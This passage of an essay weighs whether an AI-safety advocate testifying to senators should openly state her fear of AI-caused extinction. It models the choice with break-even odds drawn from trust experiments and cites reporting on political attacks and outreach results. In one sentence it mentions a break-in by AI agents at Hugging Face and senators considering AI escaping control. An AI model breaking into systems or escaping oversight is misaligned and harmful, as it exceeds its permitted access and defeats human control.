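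L consists of c, the harm she would suffer under candor anyway, and L − c, the penalty for having hidden her fear. Candor is the better choice when the odds of exposure, p / (1 − p), are higher than (g + c) / (L − c). She should therefore rarely volunteer the fear if senators think it is absurd but don't mind that she kept quiet about it. If they can accept the fear but would strongly resent her hiding it, she should volunteer it even when exposure is unlikely.

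### A worked example

Some of these numbers come from the study of Brian, the politician with the banned donation. Students' trust in him averaged 3.76 out of 9 when a committee exposed him, 4.75 when he confessed, and 5.63 when he confessed and gave his reasons. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues had no group that never heard about the donation, partly because they had little doubt that the scandal would lower his ratings, so we have to assume a baseline.

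If the baseline is 6.5 and framing gains nothing extra (g = 0), L is 6.5 − 3.76 = 2.74, c is 6.5 − 4.75 = 1.75, and the break-even is 1.75 / 2.74, or about 64 percent. If Brian gives his reasons, c falls to 0.87 and the break-even to about 32 percent. A higher baseline makes silence more attractive because he has more to lose by speaking.

| Assumed baseline | Confession alone | Confession with reasons |
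|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 64% | 32% |
| 7.5 | 74% | 50% |

These percentages are not estimates for the witness, who has no scandal to confess. The sample is also small. Even with the baseline fixed at 6.5, sampling error would let the 64 percent lie anywhere from about 40 to 88. The 32 percent is probably too low, because in the pooled study giving reasons added only about half as much trust as confessing did, which would put the break-even at about 46 percent. On the other hand, Brian confessed after the event. If listeners forgive a person who was open from the start more easily than one who confesses later, candor would lose the witness less trust than it lost Brian, and her break-even would be lower.

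Kotowski's thesis did include readers who never learned the damaging fact, so his figures need no assumed baseline. In the relationship story, confessing lowered the speaker's score by 1 point out of 100 and exposure lowered it by 8.6, so confessing breaks even when the chance of exposure is 12 percent. In the legal and bank job stories, confessing did worse than exposure, so it would not have been justified even if exposure were certain. The differences between confession and exposure could all be due to chance, and the break-even point varies widely between stories, so the experiments establish little about when confessing is worthwhile.

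### Five years of hearings

The chance that someone has exposed her grows with every year she stays in public life. If the risk is 10 percent a year, that chance reaches about 41 percent after five years (1 − 0.9⁵), which is between the 32 and 64 percent in the example. If the risk is 20 percent a year, it reaches 67 percent, which is above both.

Nobody has measured the real yearly figure, but reporters can work fast. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced the money behind the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy about a month after it began publishing. Reporters can also use old material. In 2025 Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* used a 2017 talk that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, gave to followers of effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money and counts AI risk among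 its main causes. An unnamed former defense official told Fox that Matheny had since been placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government. A RAND spokesperson replied that RAND doesn't approach AI as an existential threat.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* attacked the organizers of an open letter in which 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to slow AI down. The student newspaper based its case on forum accounts, former jobs, political donations and published lists of funders, none of which the organizers could undo.

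These cases all come from published stories, and we don't hear about the advocates nobody looked into, so 10 percent a year may be too high for a little-known witness. It is probably too low for the head of a well-funded group. The chance that matters to her is also smaller than the chance of a story, because the committee has to see the story and believe it.

The 41 percent also isn't quite the right number to compare with the break-even, because a witness exposed in the fifth year has already had four years without losing trust. Suppose she testifies once a year for five years, and any exposure comes just before a hearing. The table shows the total points of trust she could expect to lose over the five hearings, using the 6.5 baseline and a 10 percent yearly chance of exposure.

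| | If the loss halves every year | If the loss never fades |
|---|---|---|
| Candor | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| Candor with reasons | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Framing | 1.9 | 3.6 |

If both kinds of loss last equally long, framing does much better than plain candor and about as well as candor that gives reasons. But they may not. In the trust game, students soon forgave a greedy partner but were much slower to forgive one who had also lied. If senators are like that, the left-hand column applies to candor and the right-hand column to exposure. The loss is then 3.4 points for plain candor, 1.7 for candor with reasons, and 3.6 for framing. Incomplete repair multiplies L by the number of hearings still to come, while c stays mostly the same.

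### Colleagues, and the single vote

The calculation should also include harm to colleagues. If ten colleagues each lose 0.2 points when a reporter exposes the advocate, L rises from 2.74 to 4.74 and the break-even falls from 64 to 37 percent. Attackers in 2026 did treat advocates as a group. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo circulating in the White House which claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the network. It also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist who had been convicted of fraud.

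But if her candor takes the same 0.2 points from each of those ten people, c also rises by 2 and the break-even rises to 79 percent. Concern for colleagues favors candor only if exposure of her framing would hurt them more than her candor would.

A single vote with an early deadline favors framing. If the committee votes in a month and the advocate will never come back, a 10 percent yearly chance of exposure falls to less than 1 percent, and an exposé after the vote can't change the result. She would also measure success by votes rather than trust, and in the front-group experiment exposure affected students' opinions much less than their trust.

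But her opponents also know the date of the vote, and the model of attacks on credibility implies that they will attack hers hardest when she is about to win. While SB 1047 was still pending, Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* (2024) linked the bill to its backers' fears about extinction and to the effective altruist money behind them. A short deadline protects a witness much less when companies are paying people to defeat the bill than when the bill is minor.

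### Two courses in between

The witness could follow Soares's suggestion and state her larger worry, then spend most of her time on nearer harms. This is still candid, but it gives up less than ten minutes on extinction would, because she keeps much of the benefit of talking about what senators already care about.

The witness might soften her statement so much that listeners learn nothing from it. In the comments on his post for MIRI, Soares objects to saying that companies put civilization at risk "in some unlikely but extreme cases" when the speaker thinks the danger is substantial. He says a phrase like "extreme risks" lets people treat the risks as tiny one day and large the next. Another commenter advises stating the concern plainly while acknowledging that listeners may not find it obvious, since people resent hearing a disputed claim treated as settled. The witness could say, "My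 main worry is that a future AI system could kill everyone. You may not agree, and the case for this bill doesn't depend on it."

She could also lead with fraud now and tell the committee the rest later, before anyone else does. With g at zero, she can't end up better off than if she had been candid from the start, because she will have to admit both the fear and the delay. But she gains time in which members can see that her figures hold up. That could help her a good deal if a good record protects her as it protected players who defected late in the trust games.

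On Brian's figures, another year of silence carries a 10 percent chance of losing about 1 extra point of trust, an expected loss of 0.1, but it delays a loss of 1.75 by a year. Waiting therefore looks better every year until a reporter calls, so she would need to set a date for disclosure and keep to it. She would also do better to choose a quiet time, because people give more credit for a confession that nobody was about to force.

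An advocate who hasn't testified yet seems better off stating the worry first and then turning to fraud than planning to admit the worry later. A later admission is mainly useful to the many people who have already spent years leading with other issues.

### The strongest case against candor

The best argument against candor is that if an advocate thinks a bill passed this year could lower the chance that everyone dies, her reputation is a small thing to risk for it. On this view, trust ratings measure the wrong outcome. Candor is certain to do some harm and may hurt the bill's chances, while exposure would mostly harm her.

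One commenter on Soares's post argued along these lines about SB 1047. He said a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, surely not the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it. Even the friend of Soares who was later impressed by the praise for his book isn't sure that the bill should have been blunter. People may have been ready to hear about extinction in 2025 but not in 2023.

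This argument is right about some single votes. It is weaker for advocates who want a series of laws, because officials will have to take somebody's word each time about systems they can't inspect themselves. An advocate also can't keep her reasons quiet for long once her colleagues start talking. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile opinion piece, accuses the AI safety movement of posing as neutral experts until the open campaign to slow AI development exposed this. That charge would also cover people in the movement who had said nothing alarming themselves.

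The argument also assumes that candor loses support, which isn't always true. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping people out in as little as three years. For a listener like him, g is negative, because a guest who talks only about Iran seems less serious than the official himself. This is one anecdote, and Soares has a view to defend, but the witness can't tell which senators share the official's worries.

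### What should happen with each audience

**The public.** Most people will trust a safety advocate about as much after she says extinction is her main worry as before, though they will still care more about jobs. Confidence in this prediction is moderate, perhaps 70 percent. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes polling by David Shor in which 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance. The poll came soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned on television that AI could kill everyone, so some of that concern may fade. The poll also measured concern about the danger, not trust in the people who warn about it. The public's reaction to an advocate whose hidden motive was exposed is harder to predict, mainly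 because few people would hear about it.

It is also about 70 percent likely that stating the fear openly in private briefings with legislators will hurt an advocate less than she expects. The best evidence comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs politicians on extinction risk "without mincing words", as staff member Andrea writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, report that about three full-time advisers started with no contacts in December 2024. By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians, including members of the devolved legislatures, had signed ControlAI's statement. Of those who met the staff and had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5 percent signed.

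The paper discloses a conflict of interest. It compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, but no second team took a milder message to the same parliament, so we can't tell whether talk of extinction won those signatures or just didn't prevent them. Politicians who accept a meeting are also more likely to be sympathetic. The statement's wording makes signing easier too, because it says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction. A member can sign it without claiming to fear extinction personally.

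Confidence should be lower, perhaps 55 percent, that a candid witness would do at least as well as a milder one when a committee votes. According to an observer whom thezvi quotes, senators at a hearing on rogue AI in autumn 2026 took seriously the idea that AI systems could escape control, but didn't necessarily go as far as discussing extinction. The hearing followed a real break-in by AI agents at the company Hugging Face, and the break-in helped persuade the senators. The experiments on exposure suggest that a legislator who learns of a hidden motive from someone else will probably judge the advocate more harshly than if she had told him herself, but no one has tested this on legislators.

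**Hostile commentators** will attack candid and reticent advocates alike (confidence around 90 percent). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, responded to the open warnings of 2026 by accusing effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to Free Press Journal's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Slams Dangerous Ideology*. President Trump called the fears a hoax. Keeping a distance from effective altruism didn't prevent attacks either. Dario Amodei had insisted that he wasn't an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei had said she didn't identify with the term, but the White House memo put both at the center of the movement.

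Candor should at least change critics' charge from hiding an agenda to having a foolish or self-serving one. The chance of this is perhaps 60 percent, since the Dossier piece accused people of a hidden agenda while they were campaigning openly. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, saw the criticism as a chance to open up instead of retreating, because people were now curious. He may well win over some of them. The New York Post, which had called the movement a "wacky cult", will probably continue to do so.
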